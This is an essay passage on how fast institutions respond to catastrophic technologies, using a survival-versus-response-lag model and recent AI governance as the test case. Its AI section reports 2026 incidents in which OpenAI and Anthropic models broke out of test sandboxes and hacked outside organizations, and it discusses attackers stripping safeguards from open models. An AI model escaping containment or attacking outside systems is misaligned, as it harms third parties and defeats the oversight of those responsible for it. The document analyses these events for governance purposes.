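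Asilomar is good evidence that a forecast can be enough to change behavior. Although nobody had died, scientists delayed recombinant DNA work they badly wanted to do, and officials had rules in place only three or four years after the technique appeared. But it does not show that foresight prevents disasters, because the feared disaster probably would not have happened anyway. People may also agree more readily to precautions they expect to relax soon.

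The circumstances were also unusually favorable. Few laboratories could do the work, most of the leading researchers knew each other, and the NIH could withhold money from American scientists who broke its rules. The biotechnology industry barely existed. Companies later followed the guidelines voluntarily, and Congress considered several bills to make them compulsory but passed none. The organizers at Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. The secret Soviet weapons program was then starting to use genetic engineering, and a meeting of well-intentioned scientists could not have stopped it.

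The case supports the objection most strongly when the risk is an accident and the few people involved want to avoid it, a situation closest to Bostrom's Type-0. It gives much less reason for hope about people who want to cause harm, or about states that fear falling behind a rival.

### Agreeing on warning signs in advance

Some researchers want governments to decide in advance what evidence should make them act. That evidence could then prompt some of the action that would otherwise follow a disaster, without the deaths. People may also find it easier to agree on a threshold before they know whose project will cross it.

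In "Artificial Canaries" (reprinted in Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk*, 2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone propose a method for finding early warning signs. Experts first list the advances that would have to come before a particular effect of AI, such as serious harm from language models, and then diagram how those advances depend on each other. An advance that opens the way to several others makes a good "canary," named after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas. Cremer and Whittlestone want the public to use the time this warning gives them to influence what happens next.

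Astronomers have already agreed to issue a formal warning when an asteroid more than about 10 meters wide has at least a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth. In January 2025 the asteroid 2024 YR4 passed that threshold, and they warned space agencies and the United Nations. The estimated chance rose to about 3 percent, then fell almost to zero as astronomers made better observations. The system worked as intended, but under easy conditions. Anyone with a good telescope could check the claim, the possible impact was almost eight years away, and nobody stood to gain from ignoring the warning.

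Pandemics are a harder test of whether governments can act before a disaster. The WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency, then its highest level of alert, on January 30, 2020, when only 98 cases and no deaths were known outside China. Many governments did little until March, and an independent panel later called February a lost month. The warning came early enough to be useful, but it did not require anyone to respond in a particular way.

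A warning sign is therefore likely to work better if governments commit in advance to specific actions when it appears, such as releasing money or suspending a kind of experiment. But these commitments also give people a reason to dispute the sign. A company that would have to stop work after a bad test result might argue that the test was flawed, or avoid running it.

A list of warning signs also covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of. Beard and Hobson compare much popular thinking about catastrophe to the story of Noah, who survived because he knew exactly which disaster was coming. They would prefer that researchers explore many possible futures instead of trying to pick the most likely one. For some dangers, such as an easy-to-make weapon that a blogger describes online, there may be no useful warning sign.

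## Can institutions keep pace with a sudden jump in capability?

Bostrom's blogger would leave governments almost no time to act. Other dangers would leave them more time, and much of Bostrom's case for strengthening governance early depends on how much more. He compares waiting for a clear danger to letting the world sleep on, confident that it will leap out of bed when the alarm goes off. He doubts this plan because most of the necessary measures would be slow and the warning may come late.

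### The stages of a response

States have to justify, negotiate and set up an agreement before it protects anyone. Bostrom thinks holdouts and opposition at home can delay this for decades.

The ban on nuclear tests is a good example. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing in 1954. A 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, and the negotiations that produced a complete ban began only in 1994. Diplomats finished the text in 1996, and about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories now help to detect explosions. But the 1996 treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Several of them, including the United States and China, have not, and another, Russia, ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

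Mass surveillance would also take years to build, but the warning could come just hours or days before the danger. It could even come afterward if people deny the danger or officials cannot safely explain it.

Governments sometimes act much faster than they did on the test ban. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United Nations Security Council ordered every member state to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. No parliament had to ratify the order. But the Council could issue it only because its five permanent members agreed, and many governments then took years to pass and enforce the laws it required. Bostrom mentions another shortcut, in which one state imposes a solution on all the others. He adds that a state strong enough to do this would already provide a weak form of global governance.

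### An old complaint

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for the period before laws and customs catch up with new material conditions. One of his examples was industrial accidents. Machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers by the late nineteenth century, but most states did not require employers to compensate them until the 1910s. Ogburn later acknowledged that other parts of society can change before technology does.

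David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980 why governments cannot simply act sooner. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote. Lung cancer from asbestos, for example, appeared about 20 years after workers were exposed. By the time the need is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's remedy was to prefer technologies that people could still correct cheaply after finding a mistake. This is good advice for power stations but little help with a published recipe for a weapon, because nobody can make people forget it.

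Legal scholars call a similar difficulty the "pacing problem". In 2009 the writer Larry Downes said that technology changes exponentially while "social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." American email law is a common example. In 1986 Congress let investigators obtain messages stored for more than 180 days without an ordinary search warrant, at a time when few people kept old email on a provider's computers. The rule was still in the statute 30 years later, when almost everybody stored old email that way.

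Deudney applied the same worry to world politics in his 2018 essay *Turbo Change*. He thinks political orders suit particular material conditions, so accelerating technological change can make an order obsolete before people have built its replacement.

If Downes were literally right, response lags should have been growing. The lags for steamboat boilers, dynamite, hijacking and mail-order DNA were 36, 8, 12 and 24 years, in the order the dangers appeared. Four cases are too few to establish a trend, and these don't suggest one. New technology has also helped governments, which could hardly run modern tax systems or police forces without telephones and computers. The clearer change is that dangerous ideas can spread faster. A method that once spread through letters and journals can now reach most of the world in a day, so warning times may be shrinking even if response lags are not growing.

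### How long can the world wait?

A simple model shows how much the delay matters. Suppose a vulnerability opens and carries a constant hazard of *h* per year until protection is in place. The chance of getting through a very short period *dt* is 1 − *h* × *dt*. Multiplying these chances together over a response lag of *L* years gives

chance of surviving the lag = e^(−hL).

| Hazard per year | Lag of 10 years | Lag of 2 years | Lag of 1 month |
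|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 37% | 82% | 99% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 37% | 96% |

At a hazard of 1 percent a year, a ten-year lag is tolerable but not comfortable, since it carries a one in ten chance of devastation. At 50 percent, a ten-year lag is almost certainly fatal, and cutting it to two years raises the chance of survival only to 37 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of surviving, the world would need to respond within about ten and a half years at a hazard of 1 percent, 13 months at 10 percent, and two and a half months at 50 percent.

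These numbers are illustrations, since nobody knows the hazard of a technology that doesn't exist. But the formula gives the static-baseline objection a definite standard to meet. Only the product of hazard and lag matters, so if a new technology is ten times as dangerous as the last one, institutions have to respond in a tenth of the time to keep the odds the same. Greater danger may make governments hurry, but if the hazard triples and the lag only halves, the world is still worse off.

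The historical lags would be much too long for a serious vulnerability. At a hazard of 10 percent a year, the world would have about a 30 percent chance of surviving the 12 years that airport screening took, and about a 3 percent chance of surviving the 36 years that steamboat regulation took. Governments would presumably act faster if civilization were at stake, but they would have to act about ten times as fast as they did on hijacking to raise the chance of survival to nearly 90 percent.

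Warning time, *W*, reduces the period of exposure from *L* to *L* − *W*, or to zero if the warning is longer than the lag. With a ten-year lag and a 10 percent annual hazard, eight years of warning would raise the chance of survival from 37 percent to 82 percent. If the danger began three years before anybody noticed it, *W* would be −3 and the chance of survival would be 27 percent.

Some scientists say that somebody else will make a dangerous discovery if they don't. Bostrom argues in a footnote that delaying the discovery by a month could still matter if the technology then carries a significant risk every month until people have defenses. By the formula, one month less exposure improves the odds of survival by about 4 percent when the hazard is 50 percent a year, and by less than a tenth of a percent when it is 1 percent. A delay helps in this way only if people use the extra month to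 prepare.

### What the formula leaves out

Hazards are seldom constant. Bostrom expects that some black balls would at first require special equipment and skills, and that it might take several years before an average person could use them. Suppose the hazard rises steadily from zero to 50 percent a year over ten years. If institutions lagged by two years, the chance of survival would be 90 percent, compared with 37 percent if the hazard had been 50 percent from the start. With a ten-year lag, it would be only 8 percent.

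Protection doesn't usually arrive all at once either. Governments can close a few laboratories in the first week, tighten sales in the first year, and finish a treaty much later. If measures like these halved a hazard rate of 50 percent a year every year, the chance of surviving ten years would be about 49 percent instead of 0.7 percent. The best reason to think ordinary institutions could cope with a severe danger is probably that their measures can start to help long before all of them are in place. But this depends on early, partial measures working, and they might not work against Bostrom's easy bomb.

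The length of the lag is also uncertain. If it is equally likely to be two years or 18, the chance of survival at a hazard of 10 percent a year is 49 percent, compared with 37 percent for a lag of exactly ten years, the average of the two. Most of that 49 percent comes from the case in which institutions take only two years. But the formula assumes that institutions eventually succeed and that the protection lasts, and the decline of nuclear arms control is a reason to doubt both.

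Finally, several dangers may appear together. Suppose five vulnerabilities each carry a hazard of 2 percent a year and take two years to fix. If governments can work on all five at once, the chance of surviving is 82 percent. If they must fix them one at a time, the last stays open for ten years, and the chance falls to 55 percent. A similar queue has formed in chemical regulation. American manufacturers have proposed thousands of new substances, which left the Environmental Protection Agency's small staff with weeks or months for reviews that might have deserved years.

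### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can do the work of human researchers to bring many dangers at once. They think it would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

To convey what this would be like, they imagine that everything from 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times as fast. The first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who helped his brother handle the real crisis over 13 days, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

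MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that technology would speed up more than human decision-making. If everything sped up equally, the outcome would be the same, because people would have just as many thoughts and meetings between one event and the next. But people would still need time to learn, argue and sleep, and elections and legislative sessions would keep to their calendars. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this situation to a century in which technology advances at the usual pace but everybody is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

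The forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* rests on how quickly AI labor is growing. When the paper was written, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers at a given level grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent. Once AI contributed as much research as people do, the total would begin to grow extremely fast. A forum summary of the paper says that rapid progress would follow even if computing power stopped growing and AI did not improve its own software.

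Progress does not rise in proportion to research effort, because many fields depend on slow or expensive experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, and expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up more than particle physics or drug development. This unevenness may help attackers first if AI speeds up design much more than testing. A company needs clinical trials to show that a vaccine is safe, but somebody designing a pathogen has no reason to run any.

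Suppose that in ordinary times a dangerous capability takes ten years to get from the first laboratory demonstration to easy use, and that institutions take ten years to respond. They would finish just in time. If progress became ten times as fast, they would have only one year of warning. Even if they responded twice as fast, in five years, the world would be exposed for four years. Its chance of surviving that period would be 67 percent at a hazard rate of 10 percent a year, and 14 percent at a rate of 50 percent.

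MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people should prepare for rapid progress before it begins, because afterwards they would have too little time for trial and error. They do not conclude that rapid progress would be worse than the usual kind, since it could bring cures and defenses as well as weapons.

### Slow diffusion, but for whom?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will arrive as a sudden shock. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product, persuading people to adopt it, and reorganizing work and law around it. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades, even if laboratories make rapid progress.

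Electricity is their main precedent. Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to learn to redesign whole buildings and retrain workers. Caution slows adoption further in high-stakes uses. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Developers of self-driving cars spent more than two decades improving them through practice, whereas the program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing itself.

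Slow diffusion would give institutions time to respond to harms as they appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Automated trading probably played a part. About five weeks later, regulators introduced rules to pause trading in individual stocks. They could act that quickly because an agency with the necessary powers already existed, exchanges already had ways to halt trading, and the market had survived the crash.

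Delay can also be a deliberate policy. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that can learn about a new technology's risks while gradually adopting it. The best adoption path is slow at first and typically speeds up later. If the possible damage is large and grows in step with the technology's productivity, faster technological growth is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly. A technology that is improving quickly could do far more harm if it turned out to be dangerous, so it is worth learning more before relying on it. Firms may not wait that long on their own, because they don't bear all the damage they cause.

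The argument from slow diffusion works best for harms that depend on widespread use, such as the loss of jobs or the many small contributions to a Type-2b disaster. It is much weaker for an attack, which needs only one capable user. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organizational adoption. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders benefit more from a given capability, and on how well society has prepared.

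Slow adoption could even make attacks more dangerous, because it often delays defenders more than attackers. A criminal can start using a new hacking tool the day it appears, while a hospital has to find the money, test the defensive version and train its staff. Kapoor and Narayanan list hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies among the places most at risk. They point out that defenders have coped with dangerous tools before. For years, software has been better than any unaided person at finding certain security flaws, and defenders have used it well because they have better access to their own systems. But they also recall a brief period when self-spreading malware gave attackers a large advantage and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Society could tolerate that period because the damage was mostly to websites.

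Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in institutions is also limited. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan summed up preparation for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track." *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a later essay by the pair, is more pessimistic about the United States. It argues that decades of accumulating veto points have weakened the government's ability to act, and cites American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI improving itself would not remove such bottlenecks, but they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens.

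### Using the gap before everyone has it

Even a fast-moving technology may take a while to reach the people most likely to misuse it. Helen Toner calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The first AI system with a dangerous ability may need one of the world's largest computing clusters. The cost of matching it then falls quickly, and a person can often do the same thing with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

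Toner concludes that governments cannot keep such an ability scarce for long without becoming extremely intrusive. She compares the problem to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She would use the buffer to strengthen defenses instead. For biological attacks, that could mean screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, watching for outbreaks and preparing to make vaccines against many kinds of pathogen. For cyberattacks, it could mean helping power and water companies improve their security and getting new defensive tools into common use before attackers have the same abilities.

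In Toner's account, the buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when that capability becomes widely available. Better forecasting lengthens the buffer by starting it earlier. Some AI companies, for example, run trials to measure how much their models would help people make biological weapons. Short delays in releasing the most capable systems also lengthen it by postponing wide availability.

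A buffer is a form of warning time, so its value depends on how it compares with the response lag. A government might fill a warehouse with masks in a few months. Building vaccine factories or replacing the software in thousands of hospitals takes years, and the American rules on DNA orders took more than two decades. A two-year buffer would be long enough for the masks but probably not for much else, unless the work had already begun. Kapoor and Narayanan think the buffer may be even shorter. They say restricting access to advanced AI can provide at most a few months, because openly available models are not far behind the leading ones.

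Sometimes there may be no adaptation buffer. Toner notes that somebody could discover a technique that suddenly makes publicly available models much better at hacking. She is also pessimistic about the world's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats, economic disruption and international turmoil all come within a few years. She offers adaptation buffers as an answer to people misusing AI, not to AI systems escaping human control, a problem people have much less experience with.

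*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) starts from a similar concern that controlling which systems people develop and who gets them becomes harder as the number of developers grows. Such control also blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. The paper therefore proposes that societies reduce the harm a capability would do once it has spread. People can avoid harmful uses, defend against them, or remedy the damage afterwards. With an engineered pathogen, for example, sellers could refuse a suspicious DNA order, good ventilation could stop the disease from spreading, and hospitals could save some of those who caught it.

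The effects of layers like these multiply. If each of the three independently stopped two-thirds of the danger, only one twenty-seventh would be left. A hazard of 10 percent a year would fall to about 0.4 percent, and the chance of surviving ten years would rise from 37 percent to 96 percent. None of the layers would need to be nearly perfect, which is an advantage over relying on police to stop every attacker. But this calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, and a very fast or unfamiliar pathogen might get past all of them for the same reason.

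### Could AI speed up governance too?

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that institutions could work faster than they do now. They want people to build AI tools for forecasting, judging evidence, making deals and advising officials, and to remove rules that needlessly keep governments from using them. Such tools might help institutions respond more quickly if AI also leaves them less warning.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026) are skeptical of the grander versions of this hope. In *AI as Social Technology*, they mock writers who expect advanced AI to dissolve "the dross and cruft of human institutions." Some of what looks like dross is there for a reason. A court hearing or a public comment period slows a decision, but it also gives people who know about a mistake a chance to point it out.

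AI could probably do most to shorten stages that consist mainly of reading, calculating and writing. It could search medical reports for signs of an outbreak, compare hundreds of possible regulations, draft a treaty in every official language, or check satellite images for violations. It can do much less to shorten stages that depend on consent or physical work.

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a job can save no more time than that part took. Suppose a ten-year response consists of two years spent understanding the danger, one year drafting rules, four years negotiating and winning consent, and three years building and testing. If AI made the first two stages ten times as fast, the total would fall only to 7.3 years. At a hazard of 10 percent a year, the chance of survival would rise from 37 percent to 48 percent. If AI also halved the other two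 stages, the response would take 3.8 years and the chance of survival would be 68 percent. Even modest progress on the slow stages would therefore help more than speeding up the first two further.

Design may take up little of the time needed to develop and deliver a vaccine. Moderna and American government scientists settled on the genetic sequence for their COVID-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020. American regulators authorized it that December, after the developers had tested it on tens of thousands of people and factories had begun to produce it. A computer that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only two days. Better laboratory models or quicker trials could save months, but manufacturers would still have to make the doses and people would still have to agree to take them.

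Consent is harder to speed up because the delay is often deliberate. Better drafting would not get the United States and China to ratify the nuclear test ban, because some of their officials don't want to be bound by it or want to see what others will do first. Advisers using AI might help governments find bargains they had missed, but they might also help each side hold out for better terms. If officials let AI systems make agreements faster than legislators or voters could follow, those agreements might not last.

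Inspection is more promising. An AI inspector could in principle examine a secret site, report only whether the owner had broken the rules, and erase everything else it had learned. That would ease the conflict between openness and security that helped defeat the Baruch Plan. Both governments would first have to trust that the inspector had no hidden instructions, and agreeing on how to check this could take long negotiations.

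Some agreements may also become harder to reach as AI improves. MacAskill and Moorhouse think states could share power after very advanced AI arrives only if they agreed to do so beforehand. This seems plausible, because a country that doesn't know whether it will win the race to build it has a reason to insure itself against losing, which it no longer has once it has won.

AI will also help the people who cause the danger, so a faster response does not necessarily leave the world safer. Suppose AI cuts the response time from 10 years to 7.3, as in the example above, but also cuts the warning time from 5 years to 6 months. The period of exposure would grow from 5 years to 6.8, and at a hazard of 10 percent the chance of survival would fall from 61 percent to 51.

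## Are institutions keeping up with advanced AI?

Advanced AI is a current test of whether institutions adapt in time, because the technology and the efforts to govern it are both changing fast enough to compare month by month. Nobody has shown that AI is a black ball, and the harm it has done so far is far below Bostrom's threshold. Governments might also act faster if AI were killing people in large numbers. Still, their response to AI is the best recent evidence of how fast they can act.

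### How fast AI is changing

Tasks that are expensive for AI to do one year often cost almost nothing the next. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

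The cost of matching a given level of AI performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. The rate is about 75-fold a year at first, but only about 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily in between, the cost falls roughly 350-fold over those two years. A dangerous ability would therefore get cheaper fastest when defenders had had the least time to prepare for it.

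Test scores can exaggerate what AI does in practice. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that the cost of finished work also includes failed attempts and the people who check the results, and probably falls more slowly. In a November trial included in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), none of the six models tested on the group's own office tasks met the standard it expects of an employee. But an attacker may not need to meet that standard, because someone who can try a hundred times and needs to succeed only once can skip much of the checking.

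### The European Union's law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and had no special rules for general-purpose models, which can write, program and do many other things. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating. The deal they reached in December 2023 included rules for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful.

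The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for companies that make general-purpose models took effect a year later. The European Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

Enforcement therefore became possible five years and three months after the proposal, and three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. Both intervals are shorter than the eight years Parliament took to respond to dynamite. Legislators also rewrote the draft when the technology changed, as critics of a fixed governance baseline would expect. Some of the delay was deliberate, to give companies time to comply.

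In October 2023 US President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In September 2026 Trump had several technology executives sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

### The first enforcement case

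Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the Commission a chance to enforce its rules. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organizations.

Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, but the office considered the documents insufficient and formally requested more, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The first requests under the Act covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape.

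On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the investigations could begin in December or January and could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

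An investigation within six months of the first disclosure would be fast for a regulator, but Anthropic moved faster. By November 10 it had released Claude Mythos 5.2, which is less prone to escaping its test environment, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The company had therefore changed the behavior before the Commission had opened a case about it. It is good that a developer can correct a fault this quickly, but officials may spend their first investigation studying models that have already been replaced.

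It is also unclear whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as failures to assess risk, but some lawyers doubt it. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question about models that escape during testing. Legislators wrote most of the rules for models on the market, but these agents did damage without being sold.

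### Examiners by invitation

Outside evaluators can see what happens before a model is released. In early 2023, a team that later became the nonprofit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release, with limited access. By late 2026, some evaluators were working inside AI companies.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

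These arrangements partly fill the gap in the European law. An evaluator inside a laboratory might notice a badly isolated test environment before a model escaped from it, whereas the Commission learned about the summer's incidents after the hacking was over.

However, the comparison with banks makes oversight of AI companies look stronger than it is. Bank examiners have a legal right to access, and their agencies can order a bank to change its practices. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. The evaluators can embarrass a company by publishing a critical report, but neither announcement gives them the power to stop a release.

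### International agreements

A 2024 United Nations report recommended a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue about governing it. The General Assembly created both in August 2025, according to Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances*. In June 2026, the panel warned that AI was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments’ ability to adapt", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The dialogue first met that July, but GDN Online reported that governments did not intend it to produce a treaty.

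On November 23, 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted governments to share information about serious incidents and near misses. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

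A year would be very fast, given that governments needed almost three and a half years to negotiate the WHO Pandemic Agreement. Speaking to the Security Council the next day, Guterres argued that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because people held their makers to account. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wants the same for AI. Much of that accountability came only after crashes and poisonings, so he is asking governments to hold AI makers to account earlier than they usually have with other technologies.

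A smaller group had already signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, at a meeting hosted by President Macron of France. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The first press reports put the numbers at six countries and ten companies.

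The companies promised to disclose known risks, to be able to shut down models under their control, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signers agreed to improve existing ways of reporting incidents and to explore whether a new mechanism would help.

The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, criticized it as weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did take part in the discussions, though.

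These absences matter more than the vague wording. Neither of the two leading AI powers has signed, and if Nathan Sears was right, such efforts depend mainly on agreement among the great powers. Companies have a similar problem, because a developer that slows down for safety can lose customers to one that promised nothing.

### Nine weeks with Mythos

In one case, Anthropic deliberately gave defenders a head start. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it restricted the model to selected organizations, which would use it to find and repair flaws in their software. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

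This was an adaptation buffer of the kind Toner proposed, and it lasted nine weeks. The danger that prompted it was real, though less clear than the publicity suggested. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend at exploiting flaws. It was harder to tell how much Mythos helped people find flaws in practice.

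Glasswing's partners used the time before the public release to find and fix bugs. Large software makers and open-source projects then disclosed about 3.5 times as many serious vulnerabilities in June as in any month before Mythos (Emberson, *Disclosed CVEs*, 2026). APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported that, for the year as a whole, the public catalog of software flaws, whose entries are called CVEs, was growing more than 46 percent faster than forecasters had expected. Mythos may not explain the whole increase, since more people may have become interested in hunting for bugs (Epoch AI, 2026).

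Nine weeks was not long enough to finish the work. Anthropic says Glasswing has found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. At June's record pace, the organizations in Emberson's count would need at least six months to disclose that many, even if they found nothing else. The comparison is rough, because some of Glasswing's finds are probably in other organizations' software. The lag also continues after disclosure, because a hospital is protected only after it installs the repair, and until then attackers can use the public notice to learn where to look.

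How long defenders had depends on when others got similar models. If rival developers had kept to the old trend, they would have matched Mythos at exploiting flaws in about November 2026. At least one rival, OpenAI, may have come close sooner, since it disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July. One break-in doesn't prove that OpenAI's models were as good as Mythos, but it shows that Anthropic was not the only developer with a model that could hack a real company.

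For most criminals, the more important date is when they can download such a model and remove its safeguards. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. If the same lag applies to hacking ability, anyone with a good home computer could run a model like Mythos by about April 2027. The Paris Call's signers acknowledged the danger of people removing safeguards but set no rule about it.

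Anthropic's restriction therefore probably gave its chosen partners a valuable head start, and the safeguards on Fable 5 may have given everyone else more time. But Anthropic decided who counted as a defender, how long they would have, and when the safeguards were good enough. The safeguards on Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, although Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. That may well be true, since a better filter blocks fewer harmless requests, but outsiders would need to test it to know.

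### Has the public been safer?

The evidence on harm is mixed. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 reported cyberattacks in 2025 in which attackers used or probably used AI, and 177 in 2026 up to November 17. AI reportedly carried out part of the attack itself in 79 of the 177, compared with 13 of the 80 in 2025. These are counts of published reports, so part of the increase could come from journalists and security firms paying more attention.

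Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compared polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is compatible with the earlier figures, because a few hundred attacks, many of them on companies, would hardly show up in a national poll. A rare attack that shut down a single power grid would hardly show up either. Three months is also a short time for criminals to learn to use a new tool.

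### Faster than with the bomb?

On one reading, institutions are responding faster to AI than they did to nuclear weapons. Hiroshima is the obvious starting date for nuclear weapons, and ChatGPT's release is a reasonable one for AI because that is when most governments began to pay attention, though ChatGPT had hurt hardly anyone.

| Step | Nuclear weapons, from August 1945 | AI, from November 2022 |
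|---|---|---|
| A UN body to discuss the problem | 5 months (Atomic Energy Commission) | 2 years 9 months (panel and dialogue) |
| A major law in force | 1 year (US Atomic Energy Act) | 1 year 8 months (EU AI Act) |
| Outside inspectors or evaluators on site | At least 12 years (International Atomic Energy Agency) | Almost 4 years, by invitation |
| A binding agreement between the main rivals | 18 years (Partial Test Ban Treaty) | None after 4 years |

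The nuclear response was faster at first. Within a year of Hiroshima, the US Congress had put nearly all American nuclear materials under a government commission, a far stricter measure than anything in the AI Act. That was easier than it would be with AI, because the government already owned the bombs and the factories. AI belongs mostly to private companies, and more than a billion people use it.

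AI does better in the later rows of the table, and also in how soon the public learns of incidents, which the table leaves out. OpenAI and Anthropic told the public about their escaped agents within months. The Soviet government kept secret the 1983 false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dealt with, and the world did not hear of it until the 1990s. Most of the responses to AI have also come before any large disaster, as the response to gene splicing did at Asilomar.

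The other reading is that each response deals with only part of the problem, usually after the relevant ability has appeared. European law may not cover the tests in which the agents escaped. Evaluators can report what they find but have no power to forbid anything, and the Paris Call sets no limits.

The pessimists can also reply, with good reason, that institutions have less time to respond to AI than they had with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union needed four years to copy the American bomb, while open AI models catch up with the leading ones in a year or less. If copying takes a quarter of the time, institutions would have to respond four times as fast to be equally well placed. The United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years to reach their first binding agreement on nuclear weapons, and they went through the Cuban missile crisis before they did. A quarter of 18 years is four and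 a half years. By this crude measure, the United States and China would need a binding agreement on AI by about May 2027 just to match the nuclear record.

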